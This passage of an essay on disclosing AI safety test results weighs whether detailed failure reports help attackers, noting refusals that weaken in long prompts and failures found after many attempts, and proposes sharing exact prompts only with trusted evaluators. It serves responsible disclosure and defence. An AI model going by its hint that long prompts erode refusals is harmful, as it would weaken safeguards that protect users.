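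The objection that detailed reports help attackers is strongest when a failure is hard to find. If refusals weaken at 64,000 tokens, attackers can easily discover that by trying long prompts. But if a model fails only after a million carefully designed attempts, publishing the successful prompt would save them a lot of work. Cryptographers usually publish their designs, on the principle that a system should stay secure even if attackers know everything except the key. That principle doesn't apply directly to language models, because they have no such key.

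A company can publish the tested range, the threshold and whether the model passed, and give the exact prompts only to trusted evaluators until it has fixed the fault. Davies and Bearman recommend a similar restriction for raw reasoning, which can contain dangerous information and help competitors train their own models. Companies already shared raw reasoning from internal models under agreed terms in METR's pilot risk assessment. The company should still publicly disclose that a failure exists and roughly where it begins, because customers need to know when to stop trusting the model.
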